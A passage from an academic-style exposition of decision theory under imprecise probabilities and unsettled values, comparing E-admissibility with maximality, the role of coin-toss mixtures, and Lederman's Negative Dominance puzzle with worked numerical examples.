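0.4 − 0.2/cos θ + (p − 0.2) tan θ.

The credal set contains every p above 0.2. The act for θ = 0 is worth 0.2 whatever p is. The other acts are worth less than that at p = 0.2, but their value rises with p. Acts with a larger θ are worth less at p = 0.2 and rise in value faster. For example, the best act at p = 0.26 is worth about 0.209 there but only about 0.190 at p = 0.2, and it isn't worth more than the θ = 0 act until p is about 0.23.

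For every p above 0.2, some act with a small enough angle beats the constant act, so the constant act is not E-admissible. But at p = 0.2, each of those acts is worth less than 0.2, and so is any mixture that includes one of them. They are still worth less than 0.2 when p is slightly higher, so none is preferred to the constant act. If the credal set included 0.2, the constant act would be best at that point and the two rules would agree.

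### A set of valuations without its averages

Suppose again that two utility functions score careers A and B, but that the agent leaves open only these two functions and none of their averages. Let C+ be a job that scores 0.6 on both. The two scores of any mixture of A and B add up to 1, so they can't both exceed 0.6. C+ is therefore maximal even on a menu with every mixture. But the first function ranks A above C+ and the second ranks B above it, so C+ is not E-admissible.

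The separation step fails because V now consists of just two points, (0.4, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.4). Neither is in N, but their midpoint, (−0.1, −0.1), is, so no straight line can have both points on one side and N on the other.

Unlike the disagreement over H, this one holds for a range of payoffs. Suppose the compromise scores c on both functions. If c is below 0.5, some mixture beats it. If c is at least 0.5 but less than 1, no mixture beats it, but neither function ranks it first.

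Adding the averages to the set would make C+ E-admissible, because C+ comes first when the weight on the first function is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. It would not change whether C+ is maximal. If both functions rank one option above another, all their averages do too, so the agent's preferences stay the same. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) points out that a test for maximality can therefore use only the extreme points of the set.

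C+ does better than a fair coin on both functions, but Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a medical case in which rejecting such a compromise looks right. One treatment works if the patient has an allergy, another works if the patient doesn't, and success is worth 1. A third plan uses the first treatment on a sunny day and the second on a cloudy one, with a fee of 0.01 for looking up the weather.

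Two experts disagree about the chances of both allergy and sunshine, but each thinks that they are independent.

| Valuation | Chance of allergy | Chance of sun | Treat for allergy | Treat for no allergy | Follow the weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Second expert | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Equal average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

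Both experts consider the weather irrelevant and reject the plan that relies on it. But under the average of their probability functions, the patient is more likely to have the allergy if the day is sunny (0.56) than otherwise (0.44), and the weather plan ranks first. E-admissibility therefore rejects the plan if the credal set contains only the two experts' functions, but permits it if the set also includes their average. Maximality permits the plan in both cases. Adding mixtures to the menu doesn't change this, because no mixture of the two treatments is worth more than 0.55 to both experts.

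Seidenfeld and colleagues add that the case depends on treating the weather plan as a single act. If the agent can instead choose a treatment now or pay to see the weather first, they would reject paying whether or not the credal set is convex, and they believe Levi would too. So convexity leads to the odd verdict only when the agent must fix the whole plan in advance.

They also prove that an agent's E-admissible choices reveal exactly which probability functions it leaves open, if the credal set is not required to be convex. For example, when an agent chooses among A, B and a sure payoff of 0.5, the sure payoff is E-admissible only if the agent's credal set contains a probability of exactly 0.5 for the first state. An agent that leaves open only 0.25 and 0.75 must therefore reject the sure payoff, while one that also leaves open every probability between them may choose it. Under maximality,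 both agents may choose it.

### When beliefs and values are both unsettled

Convexity becomes harder to defend when utilities are unsettled as well. Suppose two people can win a gold prize, a silver prize or nothing. Both value gold at 1 and winning nothing at 0. The first thinks rain has a probability of 0.8 and values silver at 0.2. The second thinks rain has a probability of 0.2 and values silver at 0.8. A bet that pays silver if it rains is worth 0.16 to each, so both prefer a lottery with a 20% chance of gold, which is worth 0.2.

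As a compromise, averaging the two people's probabilities and utilities separately reverses a preference they share. The averages give rain a probability of 0.5 and silver a value of 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.25 and beats the lottery, even though both people prefer the lottery.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, consider two people who differ in both beliefs and values but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prizes. They prove that only the two people's own valuations respect all the strict preferences the two share, so no compromise between them does. If a single agent's gaps come from being torn between two such outlooks, its set of valuations has two members and is not convex. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that they therefore can't use separating hyperplanes in their proofs.

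We can still average the two people's expected utilities, and the result keeps every preference they share. But it doesn't correspond to one probability function and one utility function. In the example, the average is the expected utility of an agent who gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values silver at 0.32 if it rains and at 0.68 if it doesn't. If we allow a prize's value to vary with the weather, we can keep the set convex, and the proof of Walley's theorem still works. If we require silver to have the same value in any weather, we have to exclude the average.

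Levi's rule avoids the choice between the two outlooks, because it allows every pairing of beliefs with values. One pairing in the example combines the first person's beliefs with the second person's values, which makes the bet worth 0.64. An agent following Levi's rule would therefore have no preference between the bet and the lottery, although both people prefer the lottery. A defender of the rule can answer that an agent undecided about rain and, separately, about silver has no reason to exclude any pairing. That answer is less convincing if the agent is relying on two advisers who each offer their beliefs and values as a package. Schervish, Levi and their colleagues assume settled utilities to avoid this dispute.

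Under Levi's rule, Walley's theorem can fail even if the set of probability functions and the set of utility functions are both closed and convex, because the expected utilities from pairing them need not form a convex set. Suppose the agent leaves open every probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.8 and every value of silver in the same range. The bet on silver is worth 0.04 when both numbers are 0.2 and 0.64 when both are 0.8. Averaging these two valuations gives 0.5 for a bet that pays gold if it rains, 0.5 for silver and 0.34 for the bet on silver. No single pairing gives all three values, because a probability of 0.5 and a value of 0.5 make the bet on silver worth 0.25. An option that ranks first only under this average can survive every mixture without being E-admissible, as C+ does.

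## How should a choice rule treat a menu once its mixtures are added?

If an agent can toss a coin as well as choose outright, its menu grows from the original options to their convex hull. E-admissibility still permits the same original options after this change, while maximality may permit fewer. Both rules can forbid a coin toss between two options even when the agent may choose either one outright. These results help with the dispute over C, which E-admissibility rejects even when the agent has no coin.

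### The original options

An option on a menu is E-admissible there exactly when it is E-admissible in the menu's convex hull. If a valuation ranks X first on the menu, it ranks no mixture above X, because a mixture is never worth more than its best prize. The converse holds because the hull contains the menu.

The argument uses one valuation at a time, so it places no conditions on the set of valuations. It still works if the credal set lacks part of its boundary or some of its averages. Either omission can make the two rules disagree about a menu that contains all its mixtures.

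Under maximality, adding mixtures to a menu can make a permissible option impermissible, as happens to C once the menu includes the coin toss between A and B. It can never make a rejected option permissible, because any option preferred to the rejected one on the original menu is still in the convex hull.

Seidenfeld and colleagues turn this difference into one of their axioms for coherent choice functions: a rule that rejects X from the convex hull of a menu must also reject X from the menu itself. They call a rule coherent if it permits exactly the E-admissible options for some fixed set of valuations, and they prove that every coherent rule satisfies their axioms.

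Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, calls this axiom Mixing and compares it with two principles from Amartya Sen's work. One is that a rule that permits X on a menu should still permit X after other options are removed. A diner violates it if she orders chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak on hearing that the fish has run out. Maximality and E-admissibility both satisfy this principle. Together with Mixing, the principle implies that a rule permits the same original options whether or not the mixtures are added.

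Under the other principle, Union Consistency, a rule that permits X on each of two menus should also permit X on the combined menu. Someone who would choose steak over fish and over chicken should be able to choose steak when all three are available.

Mixing and Union Consistency conflict when there are preference gaps. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and C and another between B and C, so it may choose C from either pair, but it prefers a coin toss between A and B to C. By Union Consistency, it may choose C from the menu of A, B and C. But it must reject C from that menu's convex hull, which includes the coin toss, so by Mixing it must also reject C from the menu itself. Maximality satisfies Union Consistency but violates Mixing, and E-admissibility does the reverse. An agent could satisfy both principles by rejecting C from one of the pairs, but then it would no longer treat that pair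 as a gap.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for each rule, after first finding conditions for a wider family that includes both. One can think of each rule in the family as using a collection of sets of probability functions. A set rejects X if some rival has a higher expected value under every function in the set, and the rule permits X if at least one set doesn't reject it. De Bock represents each set by a coherent lower prevision, which gives the lowest expected value of each gamble under any function in the set.

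Under E-admissibility, every committee has a single member. Under maximality, if the credal set is closed, there is one committee, which contains every probability function in the set. This full committee doesn't reject C, because no single rival has higher expected utility than C under all its members, but each one-member committee does reject C. The intermediate rule that Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin proposed also fits this scheme, with committees whose members can't be too far apart.

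Within this family, the rules that satisfy Mixing are those that use E-admissibility, and the rules that use maximality are those that permit X on a menu whenever they permit it against each rival alone. If X needs support against only one rival at a time, it doesn't matter which committee the support comes from, so the committees can be merged into one.

De Bock's framework also shows what an agent must believe in order to reject C. Giving up C for A changes the payoffs by 0.6 in the first state and −0.4 in the second, and giving it up for B changes them by −0.4 and 0.6. De Bock allows an agent to judge that at least one of several changes is worth making without judging that any particular one is. An agent that follows E-admissibility makes this judgement about the two ways of giving up C. Under maximality, it would have to judge a particular change worth making. Mixing requires that if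 a lottery over the two changes is worth making, at least one of the changes is. A fair coin flip between them gains 0.1 on average in either state, so it is certainly worth making.

### Coin tosses between permitted options

When a rule permits several options, an agent might toss a coin to choose among them. But the toss is itself a mixture of those options, and the rule may not permit it.

A mixture is E-admissible only if all its prizes are best under the same valuation. This is because its average value can equal the highest value on the menu only if every prize with a positive chance has that value. The fair coin between A and B meets this condition because both are best when the probability of the first state is exactly 0.5.

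In Troffaes's example of bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, both rules permit options 1, 2 and 3. An agent that tosses a separate fair coin to choose between options 1 and 2 has an expected payoff of 2 whether the coin being bet on lands heads or tails. Option 3 pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails.

| | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Value if heads has probability 0.28 | Value if heads has probability 0.7 |
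|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.8 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.2 |
| Option 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.7 |
| Even mixture of 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Option 3 is therefore preferred to the even mixture, and both rules forbid the toss. Every other lottery over options 1 and 2 also has a preferred alternative. If the chance of option 1 is between about 34% and 94%, option 3 is preferred to the lottery. Outside that range, another lottery is preferred. For example, a 20% chance of option 1 and an 80% chance of option 2 yields 0.8 on heads and 3.2 on tails. A 30% chance of option 3 and a 70% chance of option 2 yields more in both cases, 0.9 on heads and 3.4 on tails.

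The agent may randomize, at any odds, between options 2 and 3, which are jointly best when the probability of heads is 0.4, or between options 1 and 3, which are jointly best when it is 2/3. If option 3 weren't on the menu, the agent could also randomize between options 1 and 2, because they would be jointly best when the probability of heads is 0.5.

This is odd because the agent is sure to end up with an option it was permitted to choose. It happens because options 1 and 2 are permissible for incompatible reasons. Option 1 is a good choice if heads is likely and option 2 if tails is likely, but no single valuation supports both while option 3 is available. In Bradley's simpler case, one bet gains 2 on heads and loses 2 on tails, another does the opposite, and a third option pays 1 for certain. If the probability of heads could be anything, all three are permissible, but an even mixture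 of the two bets is worth 0, which is worse than the sure payoff.

Bradley considers such cases acceptable because he doesn't read permission as endorsement. If a rule permitted only options that were equally good and better than the rest, tossing a coin between them would be harmless. But a rule for agents with preference gaps can only reject some options. Those that remain may each be good in a different way, and a lottery over them need not be good in any of those ways.

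E-admissibility can forbid a coin toss between two options even when there is no third option. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) describe an agent that leaves open just two probability functions, one strictly favouring the first option and the other strictly favouring the second. Neither function ranks the options equally, so neither ranks the toss first. Similarly, if someone choosing between a legal and a musical career leaves open only two utility functions and none of their averages, E-admissibility lets her choose either career but not toss a coin. Maximality permits the toss because it scores 0.5 on both functions and nothing is preferred to it. E-admissibility also permits the toss if the set of utility functions includes their averages, because one of those averages ranks the two careers equally.

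Nothing seems wrong with the toss in this case. The person has no preference between the careers, no third career is better than the toss, and a coin seems as good a way as any to decide. But someone who keeps E-admissibility without requiring the averages has to accept that the toss is impermissible.

### Choosing before the menu is known

Pettigrew and his co-authors are mainly interested in a more general kind of randomizing, in which an agent follows what they call a picking strategy. This is a plan, made in advance, that specifies an option, or a chance for each option, for every menu the agent might face. Its value in a given state is the expected utility of what the agent picks by following it.

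Pettigrew (2025) gives an example in *Lecture 4*. An agent will be able to buy a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins her match. It doesn't yet know the price, and considers every price from £0 to £10 equally likely. Suppose its probabilities that she will win range from 0.25 to 0.75. Both rules then require the agent to buy below £2.50 and to decline above £7.50. Between those prices, they permit either.

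One strategy is to toss a fair coin whenever the price is in the middle range. Another is to buy whenever the price is below £5, as if the probability of her winning were exactly 0.5. Pettigrew notes that the £5 cut-off has higher expected utility than the coin toss under every probability function in the range.

The cut-off is better because the agent pays less for its bets. In the middle range, it buys half the time under either strategy, so it is equally likely to hold a winning bet. But it pays £5 on average with the coin and £3.75 with the cut-off. It buys a bet in this range on a quarter of all occasions, so the cut-off saves it about 31p per occasion on average. The saving is the same whether or not the player wins, so the agent prefers the cut-off on every valuation, and both rules forbid the coin strategy.

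Pettigrew and colleagues prove that a picking strategy is E-admissible exactly when a single probability function in the agent's credal set ranks the strategy's pick first on every menu that the function gives some chance of arising. This extends the condition for a single mixture to many menus at once. So an agent that gives every permitted option some chance of being picked usually violates E-admissibility. The agent avoids this only if the credal set contains a probability function that gives no chance to any menu on which E-admissibility permits an option that the function ranks below another.

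For maximality, the result needs stronger assumptions. The agent must have a single probability distribution over the menus it might face, although its beliefs about the state can be unsettled. Whatever the probabilities of the states, the agent must have no chance of facing a menu on which two options tie for first, and some chance of facing one on which maximality permits an option that isn't best. An unknown price meets these conditions. The proof uses a theorem of Abraham Wald's to show that, for any other strategy, some strategy of maximizing expected utility under one probability function does better on average in every state.

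The results also apply when an agent has no coin or other randomizing device and simply does not know which permitted option it will pick. If it can put a precise probability on each option, its uncertainty affects the strategy's value as a lottery would, and the two rules forbid the strategy in the same way.

Pettigrew calls a theory "weakly self-undermining" if it forbids some of the strategies that always choose an option it permits. Someone who follows such a theory wouldn't be happy to let just any other follower choose for them. This doesn't show that either rule is incorrect, since both also permit some strategies that comply with them. An agent can pick one probability function from its credal set and use it for every menu. It still has preference gaps, but it resolves them all in the same direction.

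Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that one might doubt the value of this coordination, because the agent will face only one of the menus. The tennis example partly supports the doubt. Once the agent knows that the price is £4, both rules permit a coin toss, because buying and declining are worth the same if the probability of her winning is 0.4. The 31p is an average over prices the agent might have faced. It matters to someone who is writing instructions for a broker or expects to make many such choices, but it is less clear why it should matter to someone who chooses once and already knows the price.

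### Rejecting C when there is no coin

E-admissibility rejects C from the menu of A, B and C whether or not the agent has a coin, so the reason for rejecting C can't be that the agent would do better to toss one. E-admissibility even rejects C+, a compromise job that scores 0.6 on both of the agent's utility functions, although no coin toss beats it.

Levi's argument for rejecting options like C starts with a strict Bayesian who can't say what his probability is. This Bayesian doesn't know whether A or B is better, but he knows that C isn't best. Levi thinks an agent with unsettled beliefs is in the same position regarding C. The agent has declined to rule out several probability functions, but C isn't best under any of them. Levi holds that nobody should judge an option permissible if it isn't best on any valuation they leave open, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling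 it out as impossible.

For Levi, rejecting C means only judging that it isn't a candidate for the best option. He doesn't claim that C is worse than either A or B, and he thinks there are still preference gaps between all three.

He also explains why maximality permits C. Suppose we keep only the agent's pairwise preferences and ignore the valuations behind them. Since there is a gap in every pair, any ordering of A, B and C fits those preferences, including those with C at the top. The maximal options are exactly those that come first in some such ordering. But no probability the agent leaves open puts C at the top, so C is permissible only because maximality discards information that the agent has.

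Bradley prefers maximality. He finds Mixing an odd requirement because it is unclear why someone choosing from a menu should care that an option would be rejected from a larger one. This is a fair objection to Mixing as a principle in its own right, but it doesn't refute Levi, who rejects C because of the valuations and can treat Mixing as a consequence.

Bradley also objects that E-admissibility violates Union Consistency. He treats maximality as necessary for choosing well but not sufficient, and concedes that it is too permissive. One of his examples uses a coin that might have any bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays a penny for certain and a further £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet looks foolish, since it is better only if the probability of heads is below about 1% or above about 99.9%. Maximality permits it, and so does E-admissibility,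 because the second bet is best if the coin never lands heads. Bradley concludes that E-admissibility, though stricter than maximality, gives up Union Consistency without solving this problem.

But Union Consistency is less secure than the restaurant example suggests. Suppose an agent will be offered either A or C, or else B or C, and considers the two menus equally likely whatever the state. Always taking C is worth 0.4, while taking A or B, whichever is available, is worth 0.5 on average in either state. The agent's uncertainty about the menu has the same effect as tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B. Pettigrew and colleagues point out that a mixture can be understood as a choice between strategies for a menu that isn't yet known.

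The agent therefore prefers the plan of never taking C to the plan of always taking it, so maximality forbids the second plan even though it permits C on each menu separately. The same is true whenever the chance of being offered A is between 30% and 70%. So even on Bradley's preferred rule, being permitted to choose C on each of two menus doesn't always mean being permitted to plan to choose it on both. A defender can still accept Union Consistency, which concerns a menu on which A, B and C are all available, but can't support it by saying that permissions for C can always be combined.

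Levi takes a similar view of a worry that Peter Walley raised about repeated choices. Levi's two gambles each have a possible gain of 55 and a possible loss of 45, and together they guarantee a gain of 10. A cautious agent offered them one at a time might still refuse both. Levi replies that an agent that expects both offers should consider them together and accept both. If it doesn't expect the second offer, he sees no problem with it refusing the first.

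Another argument for rejecting C involves paying for a coin toss. Suppose the agent can have A or B for free, or can pay a fee worth 0.1 to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. The paid toss is worth 0.5 minus 0.1 in each state, the same as C. Maximality permits the agent to pay, because neither A nor B is better than the paid toss on every valuation. But paying seems wasteful, since the coin has nothing to do with which state is actual. An agent that refuses to pay, and treats options alike when they are worth the same on every valuation, should also reject C. The medical case has the same structure, with a fee for looking up the weather to choose between two treatments.

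*On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* examines an example that Seidenfeld raised against methods based on pairwise preferences. It concludes that judging one matter irrelevant to another has very strong consequences, which might support Mixing and E-admissibility.

The best reply is that the fee replaces an unknown chance of winning with a known one, even though it doesn't buy information about the state. Without the toss, A might be worth as little as 0.25, whereas the toss guarantees the agent an even chance, worth 0.4 after the fee. Many people prefer known chances to unknown ones, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961, and Bradley thinks a theory of choice with credal sets should be able to make sense of this preference.

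On this view, C is a hedge. If the probability of the first state is 0.25, A is worth 0.5 less than B, and the reverse is true at 0.75. C is never more than 0.35 below the best option. Bradley discusses a rule that minimizes this largest shortfall, and in a similar example it selects only the compromise. The cautious rule that compares lowest expected utilities also selects only C. Someone who follows maximality can use either rule to choose among the options that maximality permits.

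Levi also allows caution to play a part, but only among the E-admissible options, so it can never select C when A and B are both available. When only A and C are available, caution selects C. Adding B eliminates C and makes A permissible again, so the agent is like a diner whose choice between steak and chicken depends on whether there is any fish. Bradley counts this against Levi's combination of the rules, while Levi accepts it as a consequence of having no overall ranking.

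Levi shows that no single valuation recommends C, but an agent that can't settle on one valuation may still reasonably take C as a hedge, because it does tolerably well on all of them. This reason disappears if the agent can toss a coin for free, because the toss is a better hedge. It is worth 0.5 on every valuation and never falls more than 0.25 short of the best option. Levi's argument against C applies whether or not a coin is available.

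## Can a lottery be better than an option when none of its prizes is?

Someone is choosing between the legal career, the musical career and C, the job that combines them. She prefers a fair coin toss between the two careers to C, because the toss scores 0.5 on both of her utility functions and C scores 0.4 on both. But the toss will give her one of the two careers, and she doesn't prefer either of them to C.

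Her preferences violate Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some prize of the first is better than some prize of the second. A sure option counts as a lottery with one prize. Lederman (2023) introduced the principle in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* and proved that it conflicts with Independence for many agents with preference gaps. Preference by unanimous valuations always satisfies Independence, so someone who understands preference this way has to give up Negative Dominance in cases like C.

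### Why the principle is hard to give up

Negative Dominance is trivial for an agent without preference gaps. If no prize of one lottery is better than any prize of another, then for this agent every prize of the second is at least as good as every prize of the first. On any reasonable theory, the first lottery is then not better than the second.

That argument no longer works when there are gaps, but another still does. Whichever way the coin lands, the person choosing a career will end up with one she doesn't prefer to C. If she doesn't care about coin tosses for their own sake, it is hard to see what could explain her preference for the toss over C.

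Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, adds an argument from choices. A person offered A, B and C has no preference among them and may take any of the three. If A and B are then replaced by a coin toss between them, she is required to take the toss over C. Lederman finds this requirement bizarre unless the person enjoys gambling or wants to avoid making a decision.

Under E-admissibility this pattern never arises, because C is already impermissible when A and B are both available. Lederman considers this reply, which he takes from Levi, but rejects it because it seems odd that she may choose C over A and may choose C over B, but may not choose C when all three are available. Bradley prefers maximality for the same reason.

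Negative Dominance is mainly a problem for the case against C when the gaps come from unsettled values. It matters less if A and B are bets on an urn, because the final prizes are then sums of money. The toss gives an even chance of winning 1, which is better than 0.4, so preferring the toss to C is consistent with the principle unless the bets themselves count as prizes. The agent ends up with her winnings and not with a bet, so the argument about what she ends up with gives no reason to count the bets as prizes.

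### Mira and the Hard Game

In Lederman's example, Mira owns five marbles and five matchsticks and would like more of both. If someone offers her four matchsticks for two marbles, she has no preference between accepting and refusing. She still has none if the offer rises to five matchsticks. The same goes for an offer of four marbles for two matchsticks.

In the Hard Game, a fair coin decides which of the two trades she makes. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, and she would accept a free marble and a free matchstick. But she doesn't prefer either trade to what she has now.

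Lederman derives Mira's preference for the Hard Game from two premises weaker than the claim that she should prefer it because its average is good. He doesn't find that claim persuasive by itself, because an average leaves out how the goods are combined. A game in which she wins four of each good on heads and loses two of each on tails has the same average, but it contains a prize she clearly wants.

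The first premise, Unidimensional Expectations, is that when a game's prizes differ only in matchsticks or only in marbles, Mira is indifferent between playing it and receiving its average prize for certain. This is close to a definition, because Lederman stipulates that she is neutral about risk and that, at this scale, each extra marble or matchstick matters as much to her as the last. The other premise, Independence, implies that replacing part of a lottery with something she likes equally well leaves her indifferent between the original lottery and the new one.

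| Game | Equally likely results (matchsticks, marbles) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Only Matchsticks | (4, 0), (−4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Only Marbles | (0, 4), (0, −4) | (0, 0) |
| Die Roll | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | (0, 0) |
| Improved Die Roll | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | (1, 1) |
| Hard Game | (4, −2), (−2, 4) | (1, 1) |

Unidimensional Expectations implies that Mira is indifferent between her present holdings and each of two games, Only Matchsticks and Only Marbles. The Die Roll is an even mixture of these games, so by Independence she is indifferent between it and her holdings. The Improved Die Roll adds four marbles to one of the bad results and four matchsticks to the other, so she must prefer it to the Die Roll, and therefore to her holdings.

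Two results of the Improved Die Roll, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), give Mira four marbles. They differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of each is as good to her as their average, (−2, 4). The other two results both give her four matchsticks, and their average is (4, −2). Replacing each pair with its average turns the Improved Die Roll into the Hard Game. By Independence, she is indifferent between the two games, so she must prefer the Hard Game to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

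The Hard Game has the same structure as the toss between careers, with Mira's current holdings in place of C. Suppose each of her valuations gives matchsticks weight w and marbles weight 1 − w.

| Weight on matchsticks | Gain 4 matchsticks, lose 2 marbles | Gain 4 marbles, lose 2 matchsticks | Hard Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Her present holdings are worth 0, so each trade is worse on some valuation than keeping them. The game is worth 1 on every valuation.

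Marbles and matchsticks are convenient because they come in units, but Lederman's formal results don't depend on units or on neutrality about risk. The two goods could also be achievement and happiness. The conflict requires two outcomes that each have a gap with the status quo, and a third outcome on the line between them that is better than the status quo. Someone could avoid the puzzle by denying that this ever happens. For example, Mira might have a gap when trading away marbles but never when trading away matchsticks. Lederman thinks this is implausible, since someone could surely treat the two goods symmetrically.

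### Opaque sweetening

The philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzle in 2010 about a lottery over two prizes with a preference gap between them. It compares this lottery with a slightly improved version in which the prizes are also swapped. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate the puzzle with two careers and a one-dollar raise.

| | Heads | Tails |
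|---|---|---|
| Original lottery | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened lottery | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

There is a good argument for the sweetened lottery. If its two prizes swapped places, it would give a dollar more than the original whichever way the coin landed. The swap doesn't change the chance of any prize, so it shouldn't affect how good the lottery is. This reasoning relies on Stochastic Dominance, the principle that a lottery is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a higher chance of reaching some level.

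But if the coin lands heads, the choice was between being a lawyer and being a poet with an extra dollar, and the person has no preference between those. The person also has no preference between the two outcomes if it lands tails. Hare's principle of Recognition permits choosing either of two options if there is no state in which the agent would prefer one option's outcome to the other's. Recognition therefore permits taking the original lottery.

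Negative Dominance is weaker than the idea behind Recognition because it doesn't depend on which prize goes with which state. A lawyer's career with an extra dollar is better than the same career without it, so Negative Dominance allows a preference for the sweetened lottery. Rearranging the prizes makes no difference in Mira's case, because she keeps the same holdings on heads and tails if she refuses the Hard Game, and neither of its prizes is better than those holdings. So someone can take the sweetened lottery and still think that Mira needn't prefer the Hard Game.

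Lederman also uses Mira to argue against Recognition, without relying on Independence. In one game, she loses four matchsticks if a coin lands heads and wins four if it lands tails. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. On average she gains nothing from the matchstick game and one marble from the marble game, so by Unidimensional Expectations she should prefer the marble game. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, she plausibly has a preference gap between the two games' outcomes, so Recognition permits her to choose the matchstick game.

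Some defend a principle like Recognition by appealing to deference. A fully informed version of the agent, who knew how the coin had landed, would not prefer the sweetened lottery, so the agent may share that attitude in advance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose one gamble gives the better of two prizes on heads and the worse on tails, and another does the opposite. An agent who knows only that the coin is fair should be indifferent between them, even though a fully informed agent would not be.

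### Which principle should go?

An agent that keeps Independence can still use a set of valuations. It rejects C whenever the coin toss is available, and Mira must play the Hard Game. Lederman worries that this forces Mira to value something about a lottery other than how good its prizes are, even though she has no taste for gambling. He wants an explanation of why rationality requires that.

He offers a partial one. Suppose that, for any two options, either one is better for Mira or they are equally good, but it is sometimes indeterminate which is better. Then the Hard Game could be determinately better than her present holdings even though neither trade is determinately better. It seems reasonable to prefer what is determinately better. This won't satisfy people who think that neither career is better than the other, determinately or otherwise, and Lederman expects many defenders of gaps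 to hold that view.

Francis and Gustafsson think the explanation is simpler. A person has a preference gap between two careers because considerations such as salary and fulfilment favour different ones, and she can still add up each consideration across the possible results of a lottery. They object that Negative Dominance involves an "overall-ranking fetish", because it requires her to care whether one prize is better than another overall, in addition to the considerations that make it better or worse.

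In their example, a new employee can take $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or a mystery package that is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 with 30 days, which is worse than the plain offer in both respects. Someone who values money and holiday linearly would presumably take the plain offer, even if she doesn't prefer it to either possible package taken for certain.

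The coin toss between careers beats the sure option C, and the compromise job C+, which scores 0.6 on both utility functions, does better than the toss on each. Negative Dominance rules out preferring the toss to C. It also rules out preferring C+ to the toss, because C+ isn't preferred to either career. An agent who accepts the principle in order to defend C therefore also can't prefer a much better compromise to the same toss.

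A defender of Negative Dominance can answer that nobody who takes the mystery package will receive its average, $150,000 and 30 days. This is Lederman's complaint about averages, and it has some force because Francis and Gustafsson assume that one may average each consideration separately. But Lederman derives the same result from Independence together with averages of one good at a time, so the defender must also reject at least one of those.

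In Lederman's theory, Independence does not hold in general, but part of what it implies does. Under a principle he calls Good Expectations, Mira treats a lottery as equal to its average if she can rank every pair of its prizes or is indifferent between them. She is therefore indifferent between gaining one marble and one matchstick for sure and playing the game in which she either wins four of each or loses two of each. Good Expectations does not apply to the Hard Game, because there is a gap between that game's prizes. Lederman proves that Good Expectations, Stochastic Dominance and Negative Dominance are consistent with preferences like Mira's.

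On this theory, the agent does not prefer the coin toss between careers to C, so C remains maximal even when the agent has a coin. By Walley's theorem, maximality and E-admissibility agree once the menu contains all mixtures of its options. The theorem no longer applies here because it assumes that one option is preferred to another exactly when every valuation ranks it higher.

The theory has to reject some step in the derivation, most plausibly the one from the Improved Die Roll to the Hard Game. Mira is indifferent between (−2, 4) and an even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4), and between (4, −2) and an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4). But she is not indifferent when both replacements are made inside a larger lottery, although her chance of facing each part is the same as before.

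Decision theorists have long questioned whether people who dislike risk must satisfy Independence, as Maurice Allais did with the paradox he published in 1953. Lederman doesn't think this helps defend Negative Dominance, because a defender needs Mira to violate Independence even though she is neutral about risk.

Lederman leaves the choice open. He takes the puzzle to be some evidence that rational preferences have no gaps, but not strong evidence, because he distinguishes how good outcomes are from how good lotteries over them are. For example, the value of a bundle of dollar bills depends only on how many there are. The value of a casino gamble is much less clear, but that is no reason to doubt the value of the bills.

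### A coin toss between two people's lives

In *Share the Sugar* (2024, later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use Negative Dominance to argue that there are no gaps in value. Their argument is about which outcomes are better, for each person and overall, not what anyone prefers. Let a be an artist's life and b a banker's life, neither better than the other. Let a⁺ be a slightly better artist's life that is still neither better nor worse than b. A fair coin decides which lives two people will have.

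| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | first person a, second person b | first person b, second person a |
| Lottery 2 | both a⁺ | both b |

Lottery 1 gives each of two people an even chance of a or b, while Lottery 2 gives each an even chance of a⁺ or b. Lottery 2 seems better for both people and so better overall. The principle behind this is a weak form of ex ante Pareto that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good. It judges lotteries by people's prospects before the outcome is settled. Under this principle, if each person has the same chance of existing under both lotteries, one lottery is better overall when it gives someone a stochastically dominant prospect and everyone else a prospect at least as good by the same standard.

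Negative Dominance, however, implies that Lottery 2 isn't better, because none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Apart from the small improvement, each outcome of Lottery 2 differs from each outcome of Lottery 1 only in whether one person gets an artist's life or a banker's. Tarsney and colleagues argue that if the two lives are incomparable for that person, outcomes that differ only in this way are incomparable overall. A small enough improvement doesn't change this.

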